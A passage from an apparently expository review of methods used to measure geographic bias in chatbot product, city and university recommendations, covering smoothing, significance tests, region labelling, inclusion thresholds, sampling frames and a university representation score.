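The tourism benchmark is a poor match for weekend trips because it counts only international travellers, and many weekend trips stay within one country, especially one as large as the United States. The benchmark also has no American cities, so its log count ratio is undefined without smoothing. With a smoothing constant of 0.5, the lead of American over European cities in GPT-4o's recommendations rises to 28:1, and with a constant of 1 it is 17:1. These figures depend too much on the choice of constant to be worth quoting.

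The benchmark for electric cars is that the Chinese company BYD sells more of them than any other company. This concerns the right product, but one company's rank doesn't give Asia's share of the market. The researchers also mention Toyota and Hyundai as major global companies, but a company can sell many cars and few electric ones. For hotels, they name Shangri-La and Mandarin Oriental, which shows that Asia has well-known chains but not how many recommendation slots those chains should get.

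The dates don't quite match either. The tourism and car figures come from late 2025, months after the chatbots gave their answers, and the chatbots were trained on even older text.

### Laptops and the missing European makers

The researchers give no benchmark for laptops, where a comparison with Europe is hard to interpret. Europe has few sizeable laptop makers, so even a neutral recommender would be unlikely to split its recommendations evenly between American and European brands.

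GPT-4o's 143:1 ratio could arise without any bias against European laptops. Suppose, for illustration, that two European laptops were sold worldwide for every 98 American ones. A recommender that followed sales would then give Europe, on average, between one and two slots for every 71 American ones. If it filled the slots independently, it would give Europe none about a quarter of the time. Zeros in all nine consumer types would be less likely, but the researchers also dropped rarely named brands before counting, which would remove such small makers.

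The comparison with Asia is the informative one, because Asian companies make a large share of the world's laptops. GPT-4o favoured American companies over Asian ones by 2.1:1, and Gemini by 1.1:1. Adjusting for a market baseline could plausibly raise or lower either ratio.

### Does a stable skew matter whatever the baseline?

Rienecker and colleagues deliberately made the external checks a secondary part of their study, because reliable ground truth is hard to produce for many topics at once and because, they argue, the risks don't depend on it. They reason that if a chatbot gives much the same names to very different customers, companies outside the list lose visibility with all of them at once. Fewer people then buy from those companies or write about them, and later models learn from the resulting text. On this view, even a list that matched today's market perfectly could help keep that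 market from changing.

This argument about concentration is reasonable. If one brand appears in 90% of answers, a regulator doesn't need to know its fair share to see that its rivals depend heavily on one piece of software. The feedback loop is still a hypothesis, since the study measured one set of answers and didn't follow sales or later models.

The argument is less convincing as a defence of the word "favouritism", which the researchers also use. Favouring a company means giving it more than a baseline would justify. GPT-4o's lean towards Asian smartphone makers was also stable across consumer types, yet few people would call it favouritism towards Asia without first looking at who makes smartphones. Concentration can also be measured without regions. If the worry is that five names crowd out all the others, their share of slots measures it directly.

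A stable skew is most useful for tracking change. If a new version of a chatbot gives American hotels twice the lead that the old version did, on the same questions and within a few weeks, a change in the hotel market is unlikely to be the reason. The baseline cancels, as it does in a comparison between two models.

### What the significance tests establish

To test each result, Rienecker and colleagues took the nine scores for a topic, one per consumer type, and ran a one-sample t-test. The test divides the average score by its standard error, a measure of how much the average would vary from sample to sample:

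*t = average / (standard deviation / √9)*

A large *t* means the average is far from zero compared with the scatter of the nine scores. The p-value is the probability of getting a *t* at least this far from zero if the true average were zero. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

A low p-value here suggests only that the imbalance is consistent across consumer types, and so is unlikely to come from one odd group of questions. The test compares the average score with zero, which represents equal counts, and does not take market shares into account. Apart from one printed as zero, the smallest p-value in the tables is one in a trillion. Four results have exactly this value, including GPT-4o's comparison of American and European laptops, so it is probably a minimum set by the researchers or their software. Zero counts help to explain why the p-value is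 so small. If Europe has no slots for any consumer type, only the American count can vary, and the nine scores lie close together.

A p-value doesn't measure how strongly a model favours one region over another. GPT-4o favoured American options over European ones by 3.1 to 1 in electric cars (p = 0.0025), and over Asian ones by 11 to 1 in hotels, with nearly the same p-value (0.0027).

A confidence interval is more informative than a p-value. The published results don't include intervals, but one can calculate them from an average and its p-value. For GPT-4o's running shoes, the standard error of the log ratio is about 0.37, which gives a 95% interval from 1.9:1 to 10:1 around the published 4.4:1. After subtracting the footwear baseline, the interval runs from 1.4:1 to 7.7:1, so the lead is still significant but its size is very uncertain. The fifteenfold difference between GPT-4o and DeepSeek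 on weekend cities has an interval from about 5 to 44, if the two models' scores vary independently.

The 2026 tables contain 48 tests, and 44 are significant at the 0.05 level. If no real imbalance existed, about two would be significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction is a strict way to guard against such chance results, and it divides the 0.05 by the number of tests. Twenty-five results remain significant after the correction, all in favour of the United States. GPT-4o's lead over Europe in running shoes does not, and neither do GPT-4o's and DeepSeek's opposite leanings on weekend cities. The overall American lead is therefore much more secure than most of the individual results one might quote.

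### Why slots are not independent

A topic has 207 questions and up to 1,035 slots, but the slots depend on one another. The five slots in an answer come from a single reply, and a company named in one can't be named again in another. Similar questions also produce similar lists. Counting each slot as a separate piece of evidence would therefore make almost any imbalance look certain. For example, Nike appeared in 85.9% of GPT-4o's answers about running shoes, filling about 178 slots, or more than one in six of those available. These slots are better evidence of one preference for Nike than of 178 separate preferences for American companies.

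The t-test reduces this problem by giving each consumer type a single score. But the nine scores still aren't fully independent, because they all come from one model that favours the same few brands and answers questions GPT-4o wrote. The researchers also chose the nine types deliberately, not at random from all possible customers. A tenth type might well behave like the others, but the test can't guarantee that it would.

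Pooling the topics brings back the problem with zeros. In their earlier version, Rienecker and colleagues combined eleven topics with a random-effects meta-analysis, a weighted average that gives more weight to topics with more consistent scores while allowing for real differences between topics. Topics where a region has no slots tend to have very consistent and very large scores. They therefore get at least as much weight as any other topic, even though the smoothing constant largely determines their scores. For example, GPT-4o's score for dating platforms was 5.22 (185:1) against Europe, against Asia and against all other regions combined, as one would expect if every slot went to an American company.

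### Other ways to do the calculation

**Differences in shares.** The simplest alternative is to subtract one region's percentage of the slots from the other's, which needs no smoothing constant. If 71 of 115 slots are American and none are European, the difference is 62 percentage points. Monroe and colleagues warn that differences in proportions put too much emphasis on common items. In the Senate speeches they analysed, the words with the largest differences included "the" and "to". This problem is serious for a list of hundreds of brands but smaller for a comparison of two large regions.

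**Log-odds ratios with a prior.** Monroe and colleagues found that smoothed log-odds ratios exaggerate differences in rare words. After they added a small constant to every count, the most "partisan" words on abortion included "bankruptcy" and "Chinese", because a word that one party uses a few times and the other never uses gets an extreme ratio. They correct for this by dividing each log-odds ratio by its standard error, which gives a z-score. For an uncommon item, the squared standard error is roughly 1/a + 1/b, where a and b are the item's counts in the two groups after smoothing.

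The same method would work for brands, with two models in place of the two parties. Suppose each model fills 1,035 slots. A small brand wins five slots from the first model and none from the second, and a large brand wins 300 and 150. With a constant of 0.5, the odds ratio is 11 for the small brand and 2.4 for the large one, but the z-scores are 1.6 and 7.9 respectively. A z-score beyond about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance, so only the large brand gives clear evidence that the models differ.

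Monroe and colleagues also replaced the uniform constant with a *Dirichlet prior*, a set of imaginary extra counts divided among the words in proportion to how common each word was in Senate speeches generally. The extra counts pull the two parties' odds towards each other, so a difference appears only when the data are strong enough to overcome them. With a prior of 1,000 slots per model, the small brand's ratio falls from 11:1 to 3.1:1 and the large brand's from 2.4:1 to 1.5:1. The researcher still has to choose how many imaginary slots to add, so the prior is also arbitrary, though better motivated than the uniform constant. The z-scores also treat every word or slot as an independent draw, which makes them too large for recommendations.

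They tested a stricter version of the method on speeches congratulating sports teams, where the parties had no reason to differ, and found only a handful of words that leaned very slightly towards one party. A researcher studying chatbots could do the same check by comparing two runs of a single model, since any "bias" between them would be an error of the method.

**Regression on slots.** A logistic regression predicts the odds that a slot is American from several variables at once, such as the model, the topic and the consumer type. Monroe and colleagues note that a regression with the group as its only predictor gives the ordinary log-odds ratio. Adding the topic lets a researcher compare GPT-4o with DeepSeek while holding the subject of the question fixed, and a baseline such as ln(4/3) can be added as a fixed term. The regression must account for which slots came from the same question,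 and ideally which ones name the same brand, or it will treat them as independent. Zeros are a problem here too, because they can make the estimate infinite unless the researcher adds a prior.

**Bootstrap intervals over questions.** A bootstrap simulates repeating the study with different questions. For each consumer type, the researcher draws 23 questions at random from the original 23, allowing repeats, and keeps all five slots of every answer together. The researcher then recalculates the average log count ratio, repeats this several thousand times, and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. To compare two models, the researcher uses the same drawn questions for both.

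For a study like this one, the bootstrap is probably the best first choice. It keeps the slots from each answer together, gives an interval instead of just a p-value, and needs only the answers that the researchers already have. However, if no answer names a European laptop, no random selection of those answers will name one either, and the interval will look far too narrow. The bootstrap also doesn't account for the effect of GPT-4o's style of question, so a question set written by people in several countries could still produce a ratio outside the interval.

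## Assigning entities to regions and choosing which to count

Before calculating a log count ratio, a researcher has to decide which region each entity belongs to and which entities to count. Either decision can create or remove an American lead.

### Where a company comes from

Rienecker and colleagues assigned each company to the region of its primary headquarters. A researcher could instead use the company's country of registration, the location of its ultimate owner, the country where the brand began, or the place where it makes its products. These rules often give the same result, but they would place some well-known companies in different regions.

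| Rule | T-Mobile US | Volvo Cars | Lenovo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | United States | Sweden | China, with another head office in the United States |
| Legal seat | United States | Sweden | Hong Kong |
| Ultimate owner | Germany | China | No majority owner, but the largest shareholder is Chinese |
| Brand origin | Germany | Sweden | China |
| Place of manufacture | Not applicable | Several countries, including Sweden and China | Several countries, including China and Mexico |

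T-Mobile US has its headquarters in Bellevue, Washington, but the German group Deutsche Telekom reports that it held 52.8% of the company in February 2026. Suppose a chatbot's answers about telephone providers name T-Mobile 100 times, Verizon 90 times, AT&T 80 times and European companies 70 times. By headquarters, the United States has 270 slots, and the log count ratio is

*ln((270 + 0.5) / (70 + 0.5)) = 1.34*

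or 3.8 American slots for each European one. By ownership, T-Mobile's 100 slots move to Europe and each side has 170:

*ln((170 + 0.5) / (170 + 0.5)) = 0*

Changing one company's label removes the entire lead, although the chatbot's answers are the same.

Something similar may be true of GPT-4o, which named T-Mobile in 93.2% of its answers about providers. GPT-4o's published scores imply about 69 American slots and 18 European ones per consumer type. T-Mobile filled about 21 slots, more than the European total, so the researchers must have counted it as American. Counting it as European would leave about 48 American slots and 39 European ones, cutting the American lead from 3.8:1 to about 1.2:1. This estimate is rough because it treats averages of logarithms as ordinary averages and assumes that Asian providers filled no slots.

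A baseline has to use the same labels as the model's answers. In the invented case, suppose the three American-based companies have 80 million customers each and the European ones have 120 million in total. The baseline by headquarters is ln(240/120), or 0.69, and subtracting it from the unadjusted score of 1.34 leaves 0.65. The baseline by ownership is ln(160/200), or −0.22, and subtracting it from the unadjusted score of 0 leaves 0.22. Switching labels therefore changes the adjusted score by 0.43 and the unadjusted score by 1.34. A study without a baseline is more sensitive to whether companies are assigned by headquarters or by ownership.

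Ownership also changes over time. Ford bought Volvo Cars in 1999 and sold it to the Chinese group Geely in 2010. Classifying companies by ownership would therefore make Volvo American for those eleven years and Chinese since then, though most drivers presumably still thought of it as Swedish.

Lenovo is hard to classify even under the headquarters rule because it has head offices in Beijing and North Carolina. Gemini named Lenovo in 69.9% of its laptop answers, and its laptop slots went to American and Asian makers at a ratio of 1.1:1. If the researchers counted Lenovo as Asian, as seems likely, relabelling it as American would raise that ratio to roughly 2.7:1. Few people would call Lenovo American, but a researcher who applies the headquarters rule strictly needs a way to choose between the two offices.

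### Choosing a rule

The best rule depends on why the researcher cares about regions. Ownership suits a study of who profits from recommendations, and headquarters location suits a study of head-office jobs. A study of factory jobs would need the place of manufacture, which could reverse some results. GPT-4o gave American running-shoe brands 7.2 slots for every slot it gave Asian brands, but Nike makes most of its shoes in Vietnam, Indonesia and China. Nearly all of Nike's slots would be Asian if they were counted by place of manufacture. Brand origin seems closest to what people mean when they worry about one country's culture crowding out others.

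Universities and cities are easier to assign to a region than companies, because they rarely have foreign owners and don't move. A few cases still need a decision, such as New York University, which has a campus in Abu Dhabi, and Istanbul, which lies in both Europe and Asia.

Ownership can also matter for reasons unrelated to nationality. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study that swaps company names in otherwise identical text, grouped its results by region and type of ownership. Models generally rated publicly traded companies higher for product quality than private or state-owned ones, and wrote about them more positively, but also rated them more likely to have broken rules. European companies scored well on quality and sentiment, while African companies scored poorly on both but had lower predicted rates of violations.

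If one region has more state-owned companies than another, part of the gap between the regions may come from ownership. A researcher who records only the region can't separate the effect of ownership from that of region. The direction of the gap also depends on the question, since the African companies that did badly on quality did well on compliance.

### One country against two continents

The 2026 tables compare the United States with Europe and with Asia separately, which makes the American lead look larger than it is against the rest of the world combined. If half of a model's slots are American, a quarter European and a quarter Asian, the ratio is 2:1 against each region but 1:1 against the two together.

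GPT-4o's results for five topics in the earlier version by Rienecker and colleagues show how much this matters.

| Topic | American slots per European slot | American slots per Asian slot | American slots per non-American slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Hotel chains | 3.2 | 11.1 | 0.98 |
| Running shoes | 4.4 | 7.2 | 2.1 |
| Smartphones | 18.0 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Universities | 8.6 | 143 | 7.2 |

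American hotels have a large lead over European and Asian hotels separately, but split the slots about evenly with all non-American hotels combined. For every 100 American slots, the scores imply about 31 European slots, 9 Asian ones and 102 non-American ones in total, which leaves about 60 for the rest of the world. The exact number is uncertain because the scores are averages of logarithms, but chains from outside the three regions must have received a large share. Four Seasons, which has its headquarters in Toronto, may well be one of the few Canadian entities in the data. The 2026 tables have no category for such a company, so a reader would conclude from them that GPT-4o strongly favours American hotels, even though about half of the hotel slots went to non-American ones.

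The combined figure is also problematic because an even split between the United States and the rest of the world gives half of the slots to a country with about 4% of the world's people and about a quarter of its economic output.

Grouping by continent also hides differences between countries. Two models could have the same score for Asia even if one treated Japanese, South Korean and Indian companies alike and the other constantly recommended Japanese and South Korean companies but never Indian ones.

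Comparing countries would solve this, but Rienecker and colleagues write that no European or Asian country appeared more than a few times, too few for a statistically meaningful comparison. They must be counting entities rather than slots, because Samsung alone gave South Korea about 201 slots by appearing in 97.1% of GPT-4o's smartphone answers. The researchers could have calculated a ratio between the United States and South Korea, but it would mostly have measured how often GPT-4o recommended Samsung.

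This is a good reason not to report results by country, but it also applies to some regional results. If two or three companies fill most of a continent's slots, the continent's score mostly reflects those companies.

### The modifiable areal unit problem

Geographers have studied a similar difficulty, the *modifiable areal unit problem*, for decades. When a researcher groups data by area, the same data can give different results depending on the size of the areas (the *scale* problem) and the position of their borders (the *zoning* problem).

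*The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)* (Wong, 2004) notes that the Census Bureau divides the United States into nine divisions and the Environmental Protection Agency divides it into ten regions, so the same national data produce different regional statistics. In Washington, D.C., 69% of residents were non-white, but Wong calculated 72% using census tracts and 56% using zip codes.

The choice of geographic unit can change the relationship between two quantities even more. In *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem in Political Science*, Lee, Rogers and Soifer (2025) correlated population density with the Democratic vote in the 2020 US presidential election, using units that ranged from towns to congressional districts. The correlation was usually positive, but its strength depended on the unit. With congressional districts, it was almost perfectly negative in Idaho and almost perfectly positive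 in Minnesota.

They also scattered 10,000 artificial observations over a grid, combined the cells into blocks of different sizes and shifted the blocks by one cell at a time. In one set of simulations, a variable's true relationship with the outcome, measured in single cells, was significant and negative, but in most of the block maps it was significant and positive.

Both problems occur in studies of recommendations. A researcher has to choose whether to count by country or by continent, which is a matter of scale, and which region to put Britain in, which is a matter of zoning. For example, GPT-4o's answer about universities with research parks listed Stanford, MIT, Berkeley, Cambridge and Oxford. If Britain is grouped with Europe, the United States leads by three to two. If the researcher instead groups Britain with the United States to test for a bias towards English-speaking countries,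 that group has all five universities and continental Europe has none.

The analogy is limited because a regional ratio is simple arithmetic, and anyone with the count for each entity can redraw the borders and see the effect. The risk is greater in studies that try to explain the imbalance, for example by correlating each country's slots with its wealth or with the amount of text about it. The simulations suggest that such a correlation could weaken or reverse if the researcher used continents instead of countries.

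Lee and colleagues recommend that researchers justify their units from theory before looking at results. If several maps are equally defensible, the next best option is to repeat the analysis on many of them. Checking only one alternative provides weak evidence, because two maps can give the same result by chance. For chatbots, markets are probably easier to justify from theory than continents, because laptop makers compete worldwide, telephone providers compete within a country, and few companies compete across exactly one continent.

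### How a 5% threshold changes the result

An *inclusion threshold* is the minimum share of answers in which an entity must appear for researchers to count it. Rienecker and colleagues excluded entities that appeared in fewer than 5% of the answers on a topic. With 207 answers, an entity must appear in at least 11. They say they wanted a manageable but representative dataset.

Setting a minimum number of times an entity must be recommended makes the work manageable, since someone has to look up the headquarters of every company on the list. It also removes many one-off mistakes. But it can make the data much less representative if one region's recommendations are spread over more entities than another's.

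Suppose that, in 207 answers, a chatbot names five American cities 40 times each and eight European cities 10 times each. The United States then has 200 slots and Europe has 80. The table shows the log count ratio of these totals under four thresholds.

| Threshold | Appearances needed | American slots | European slots | Log count ratio | As a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 200 | 80 | 0.91 | 2.5:1 |
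| 4% | 9 | 200 | 80 | 0.91 | 2.5:1 |
| 5% | 11 | 200 | 0 | 5.99 | 401:1 |
| 20% | 42 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1:1 |

A 5% cutoff excludes all eight European cities, which turns a modest American lead into an enormous one. If each of the eight had appeared one more time, all would have been kept and the ratio would have been 2.3:1. A 20% cutoff also excludes the American cities, which makes the chatbot look perfectly balanced.

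Real markets are often uneven in this way. Three large companies dominate mobile service in the United States, while the leading operators in Europe differ by country. A chatbot that recommended a suitable operator to users all over Europe might name dozens of companies, each in fewer than 5% of answers. The threshold would remove them, so adapting better to European users would make the chatbot's recommendations look more American.

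Gemini's recommendations of weekend cities may be a real example of this. The ratio of American cities to those in all other regions combined was 47:1, the same as the ratios to Europe and to Asia, so no city outside the United States can have met the threshold. With a count of zero for the other regions, 47:1 corresponds to about 23 American slots per consumer type, or roughly 209 in all. The ratio is therefore based on about a fifth of the 1,035 available slots.

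The other four-fifths could be missing because Gemini often named no cities, or because it named many cities a few times each and the threshold removed them. Even the city it named most often appeared in fewer than a third of its answers, so its recommendations were certainly varied. The true ratio could be far below 47:1 if many of the removed cities were European or Asian, or close to it if nearly all were small American towns. The published tables aren't enough to tell which is the case, but the count before filtering would be.

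The finding that no entities came from Africa or South America applies only to the filtered data. The chatbots may have named Cape Town or Buenos Aires several times, but not often enough to reach the threshold.

The threshold is 11 appearances only if Rienecker and colleagues applied the percentage to each model separately, which their description leaves unclear. If they pooled the 621 answers from all three models, an entity would need 32 appearances to be counted. A European brand that DeepSeek named 31 times, in 15% of its answers, would then be excluded if the other two models never named it. Pooling would therefore tend to exclude the entities on which the models differ.

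### Where the list of entities comes from

A *sampling frame* is the list of entities that a study could count. In ChoiceEval, the frame is the set of entities that the three chatbots named often enough. Other studies start from a ranking, a list written by another model or a full listing of businesses, and each frame supports different conclusions.

| Sampling frame | What it can show | What it can't show |
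|---|---|---|
| Names given by the model | Which entities users see, and how often | How many suitable entities the model left out |
| A published ranking | Whether the model favours some regions among ranked entities | How it treats entities that the ranking omits |
| A list written by another model | How the tested model treats the listed entities | How it treats entities that the other model didn't know or didn't list |
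| A full census | What share of existing entities the model names, and where the others are | Whether the entities left out were good enough to recommend |

If a chatbot names 10 Portuguese hotels, researchers need a fuller list, such as a census, to tell whether it left out 50 others or 5,000. *Invisible to the Machine* (2026) compares recommendations of restaurants, cafes and bars with a complete census of the local market.

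An omission isn't necessarily an error, though. The study's questions include a request for a calm cafe for meeting an investor, and a full census contains many places that wouldn't suit that meeting.

A ranking takes less work to use as a comparison list, but the regional shares depend on how much of it the researcher uses, such as the top ten or the whole QS catalogue. Rankings also tend to list prominent entities, so they are poorly suited to studying obscure ones.

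A model can quickly write a list that includes entities from every country. But even a list of 1,200 companies would contain only those that the model had learned about and happened to recall. If it can name many American software companies but only the largest Nigerian bank, the test will compare ordinary American companies with an exceptional Nigerian one. That could hide a bias against Nigerian companies, because the one on the list is famous enough to avoid it. The risk is greater if the model being tested is the one that wrote the list, or a closely related one.

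An entity can be missing from an open answer because the model lacks information about it or ranks others higher. Comparing two frames helps to separate these explanations. *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (2026) ran two parallel experiments on restaurant recommendations in 304 neighbourhoods of five American cities. In one, the models had to name exactly ten venues near a neighbourhood's centre without being told which venues existed. In the other, the researchers built a set of candidates from all the food businesses listed within five kilometres.

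If a model names a restaurant only after seeing it on a list, it probably failed to recall it in the open question. Not knowing the name can't be the reason if the model still doesn't choose the restaurant from the list. The same design would work for universities or laptops, and could show whether Europe's absence from GPT-4o's laptop recommendations is due to failed recall or to preference.

### List length

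Rienecker and colleagues kept the first five recommendations from each answer. In the earlier version, they justify this by citing research showing that people seldom consider more than three to five options. They also cite studies of search engines, where the top three results received over 70% of clicks. Users looked at the top two results about equally often but chose the first almost three times as often.

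These findings support a short list, but they also suggest that the slots shouldn't all count equally. GPT-4o's answer about punctual airlines listed three American companies, then two Japanese ones. The smoothed ratio of American to Asian airlines is 1.4:1 (3.5 to 2.5) across all five slots, but 7:1 (3.5 to 0.5) across the first three. One answer isn't evidence of a pattern, but if a model usually puts American names first, weighting five slots equally will understate their advantage.

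The length of the list also affects the ratio when a region has few companies to name. Apple and Google are the only large American phone makers, unless the researcher counts Motorola, which has its headquarters in Chicago but belongs to Lenovo. A list of five phone makers will therefore almost always include Asian ones. Apple, Google and three Asian companies would give an American-to-Asian ratio of 0.67:1, close to GPT-4o's published ratio of 0.70:1. The model's apparent lean towards Asian phones may reflect only the shortage of American companies, and a list of two could have shown an even split or an American lead.

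### Duplicate and invented names

Merging duplicate names can decide whether an entity passes the threshold. If a chatbot writes "Kraków" in eight answers and "Krakow" in six, the city has 14 appearances and passes the minimum of 11. Unless someone merges the spellings, each falls short and the city is excluded. Names from other languages or alphabets tend to have more English spellings, so Europe and Asia would probably lose more slots than the United States if names were merged carelessly. A human reviewer merged the names in ChoiceEval, so the risk is small there, but it is larger in a study that relies on exact matching.

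The order of voting and merging also matters. In ChoiceEval, the reviewer merged names after GPT-4o's five simulated experts had voted on each answer, so two versions of a name could have split the vote or taken two of the five slots. The human check found no errors after merging, so this can't have happened often.

Merging brands that belong to one company is harder. Marriott owns Ritz-Carlton, Westin and Sheraton. An answer that names all three gives the United States three slots if the researcher counts brands, and one if the researcher counts companies. Either choice is defensible, since a traveller chooses between brands but the money goes to one group. The baseline has to use the same unit, so a researcher who counts hotel brands in the answers can't compare them with a list of companies.

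Chatbots also sometimes name things that don't exist. If one invents a hotel in Lisbon, a simple count adds a recommendation to Europe's total that no European business can benefit from. An inclusion threshold removes most inventions, because a model is unlikely to invent the same hotel 11 times. Without a threshold, the researcher has to check each name against a directory or map.

A study should report the rate of invented names for each region rather than silently delete them. A model may invent names more often for places that its training text rarely mentions, and users there would then get fewer usable recommendations even if their region's share of slots looked fair. The study should also separately count real businesses that have closed or changed their names, because naming them suggests that the model's information is outdated rather than invented.

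### Checks to report

The most useful thing a study can publish is a table with one row per slot, giving the question, the model, the entity's position in the answer, its original and merged names, and its location under each rule. ChoiceEval would need at most 1,035 rows per model and topic. Readers could then apply their own regional boundaries and would not have to reconstruct T-Mobile's region from published averages.

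Researchers should state their main region label and threshold in advance, with reasons, and also report results under the alternatives. For companies, the labels compared would include at least the locations of the headquarters and the ultimate owner. Thresholds of zero, 2%, 5% and 10% would show whether the ratio is stable, and the share of slots remaining at each threshold would show how much of the model's behaviour the ratio describes. Recalculating the ratio with only the first slot, the first three and all five would test the effect of list length.

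If labelling every rare name is too expensive, the researcher could label a random sample of the names below the threshold and use it to estimate their regional split. Even a sample of 100 names would probably have shown whether Gemini's missing weekend cities were American.

Two people should assign the labels independently and report how often they disagreed. They will probably agree on most companies, so the researcher should list the disputed ones and report how the result changes when each is assigned to the other region. Repeating the analysis without each region's most frequent entity in turn is also useful. If the American lead in telephone service depends on T-Mobile, the finding is about T-Mobile, and the claim about American companies in general needs more evidence.

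## University recommendations for simulated students

The chatbots tested in ChoiceEval named Stanford most often, but the questions didn't give the student's nationality, so the models may have answered as they would for an American. Studies with simulated students avoid this ambiguity by stating in the prompt where the student comes from.

Real students also ask chatbots for this kind of advice. *How AI is influencing students' university decisions* (Seith, 2026) reports research in which AI had influenced nearly a quarter of international school students' decisions about university. In September 2025, INTO, a company that recruits international students, surveyed more than 1,600 new international students in the US and UK (*The ChatGPT Generation*). About one in six had used AI in their initial search, and 96% of those users found its guidance at least as good as that from traditional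 sources, although they were unlikely to know which universities it had left out.

### 360 invented students

The main study of this kind is *Where Should I Study?*, which Krithi Shailya and three colleagues at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras published in December 2025. They combined 40 nationalities, three genders (male, female and transgender) and three economic classes (low, moderate and high) into 360 profiles. Each simulated student was finishing an undergraduate degree and asked for three universities with master's programmes "where I have a good chance of acceptance". The researchers ran each prompt ten times on each model because answers vary between runs. They also tested a version of the prompt that asked for regionally accessible universities and another that added a field of study and a strong academic record.

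The researchers tested Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Google's Gemma-7B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B. These are small models from 2024, with seven or eight billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and are far less capable than the leading chatbots of 2026. The researchers chose them because they are cheap to run and practical for chatbots, and warn that larger models may behave differently.

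### Where the recommended universities were

Depending on the model, 52% to 80% of the recommendations were for universities in the United States or the United Kingdom. The researchers' sampling frame was the 2024 QS World University Rankings, which list 1,503 universities. Of these, 197 are in the United States and 90 are in the United Kingdom, or 19% together. The odds that a recommended university was in one of these countries were therefore 4.6 to 17 times the odds for a university drawn at random from the list. But eight of the QS top ten for 2025 are also in these two countries, which equals the highest share among the models, 80%.

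Llama named 481 different universities, Mistral 229 and Gemma 96. Llama's were in 61 countries according to the paper's appendix, or 58 according to its abstract, while Mistral's were in 27 and Gemma's in 22. The researchers describe this as 48% of the globe for Llama and 17.4% for Gemma, but those percentages fit a total of about 120 countries, the number in the catalogue. Llama's universities were in less than a third of the world's roughly 195 countries, and Gemma's were in about a ninth.

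Llama also had more chances to name different universities. At three universities per answer, 3,600 answers would give 10,800 recommendations per model, but the paper reports 13,176 for Llama and 6,900 for Gemma.

In a further test, the prompt gave only the student's nationality. The table shows the university that each model then recommended most often.

| Nationality | Gemma | Llama | Mistral |
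|---|---|---|---|
| American | Chicago | Edinburgh | UC Berkeley |
| British | Oxford | Edinburgh | Imperial College London |
| Chinese | Oxford | Edinburgh | MIT |
| Cuban | Oxford | Edinburgh | UC Berkeley |
| Indian | Oxford | Edinburgh | Illinois Urbana-Champaign |
| Nigerian | Oxford | Edinburgh | Manchester |

All of these universities are American or British. Assuming the student is American can't explain this, because the prompt gave the student's nationality and Llama recommended Edinburgh even to Americans. Gender mainly affected the suggested subject. Transgender students were disproportionately recommended gender studies and social work.

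### Building the Geographic Representation Score

The researchers designed the Geographic Representation Score (GRS) to show whether a model can recommend a good range of universities in each country. The score has three components.

*Representation* is the share of a country's catalogued universities that the model recommended at least once. *Availability* is the country's share of the whole catalogue. The researchers divide one by the other and cap the result at 1:

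*scaled representation = min(1, representation / availability)*

*Reputational coverage* is the average reputation of the universities recommended in that country, weighted by how often the model recommended each one. As defined in the paper, a country's best-ranked university has a reputation of 1 and its worst-ranked has 0. The final score is

*GRS = √(scaled representation × reputational coverage)*

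The formula multiplies the two parts, so the score is zero if either part is zero. Gemma's results for Canada and the United States illustrate the formula. The paper gives the fractions, and the whole numbers can be calculated from them.

| Step | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Universities in the catalogue | 30 | 197 |
| Different universities recommended | 7 | 21 |
| Representation | 0.2333 | 0.1066 |
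| Availability | 0.0200 | 0.1311 |
| Representation / availability | 11.7, capped at 1 | 0.81 |
| Reputational coverage | 0.9698 | 0.9731 |
| GRS | 0.985 | 0.890 |

The researchers interpret a scaled representation below 1 as under-representation. Gemma under-represents American universities by this standard, even though American and British universities together made up at least 52% of its recommendations.

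### Breadth of coverage and share of slots

The United States can dominate the lists and still score below Canada on representation, because this measure counts each recommended university only once, so Stanford adds the same amount whether it is recommended once or 2,000 times.

The formula also divides by the size of the country's university sector twice, once in representation and again through availability. If a country has *N* universities in the catalogue and the model names *n* of them, scaled representation before the cap is

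*1,503 × n / N²*

To reach the cap on a country's representation score, a model has to name 26 different universities for the United States, six for Britain and one for Canada. One is enough for any country with 38 or fewer universities in the catalogue. If a model filled 10,799 of the 10,800 slots with 26 American universities and the last with the University of Toronto, it would get the maximum representation score for both countries.

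A model that named exactly a tenth of every country's universities would still score 0.76 for the United States and 1 for the United Kingdom. A simpler measure of breadth would compare a country's share of the different universities named with its share of the catalogue. By that measure, Gemma over-represented both the United States and Canada. American universities made up 21 of the 96 it named, 1.7 times their share of the catalogue, and Canadian universities made up 7, or 3.7 times their share.

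A model's geographic bias can look very different depending on whether one counts the distinct universities it names or the total recommendations each country receives. The catalogue's American and British universities account for about a quarter of the 481 names Llama produced, but the two countries received at least 52% of its recommendations. The number of recommendations matters more to a country competing for students, while the range of names affects whether a little-known university appears at all.

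### Why India scored zero

India has 46 universities in the catalogue and a GRS of zero for all three models. Gemma and Mistral recommended none of the 46. Llama recommended one, which gives a scaled representation of 0.71, but that university's reputation score was zero, so the GRS was also zero. The researchers call India "completely invisible", a slight overstatement for Llama, which named one Indian university in about 13,000 recommendations.

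Nigeria's scores show another difficulty. The country has two universities in the catalogue and Llama named both, so its representation score was perfect, but its reputational coverage was 0.0829. On a national scale, where the better university scores 1 and the other 0, Llama must have chosen the lower-ranked one 92% of the time. A likelier explanation is that the researchers used a worldwide scale, where rank 1 scores 1 and rank 1,200 scores 0. A university in the QS band from 1,001 to 1,200 would then score about 0.083, almost exactly the published figure. In that case the GRS penalises countries whose best universities rank low worldwide, which the national scale was meant to prevent.

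Some of the zeros may come from mismatched names. The researchers don't explain how they matched the models' answers to the catalogue, and a program that failed to link "IIT Bombay" to the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay would produce a zero even if a model often recommended the school. Gemma's score for Australia was also zero, although the researchers list Australia among the countries that the three models' recommendations focused on. Anyone who wants to rely on the zeros should first check them against the raw answers.

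The catalogue covers only a small share of the universities in some countries. Nigeria has more than 200 universities, and any that QS doesn't rank gets a reputation score of zero. *Assessing Agentic Large Language Models in Multilingual National Bias* (2025), which had a model score universities in sets of three, used an even narrower selection. It chose countries with at least three universities in the QS top 100 and extended this to the top 200 only for its "Global South" category.

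### Distance as a measure of access

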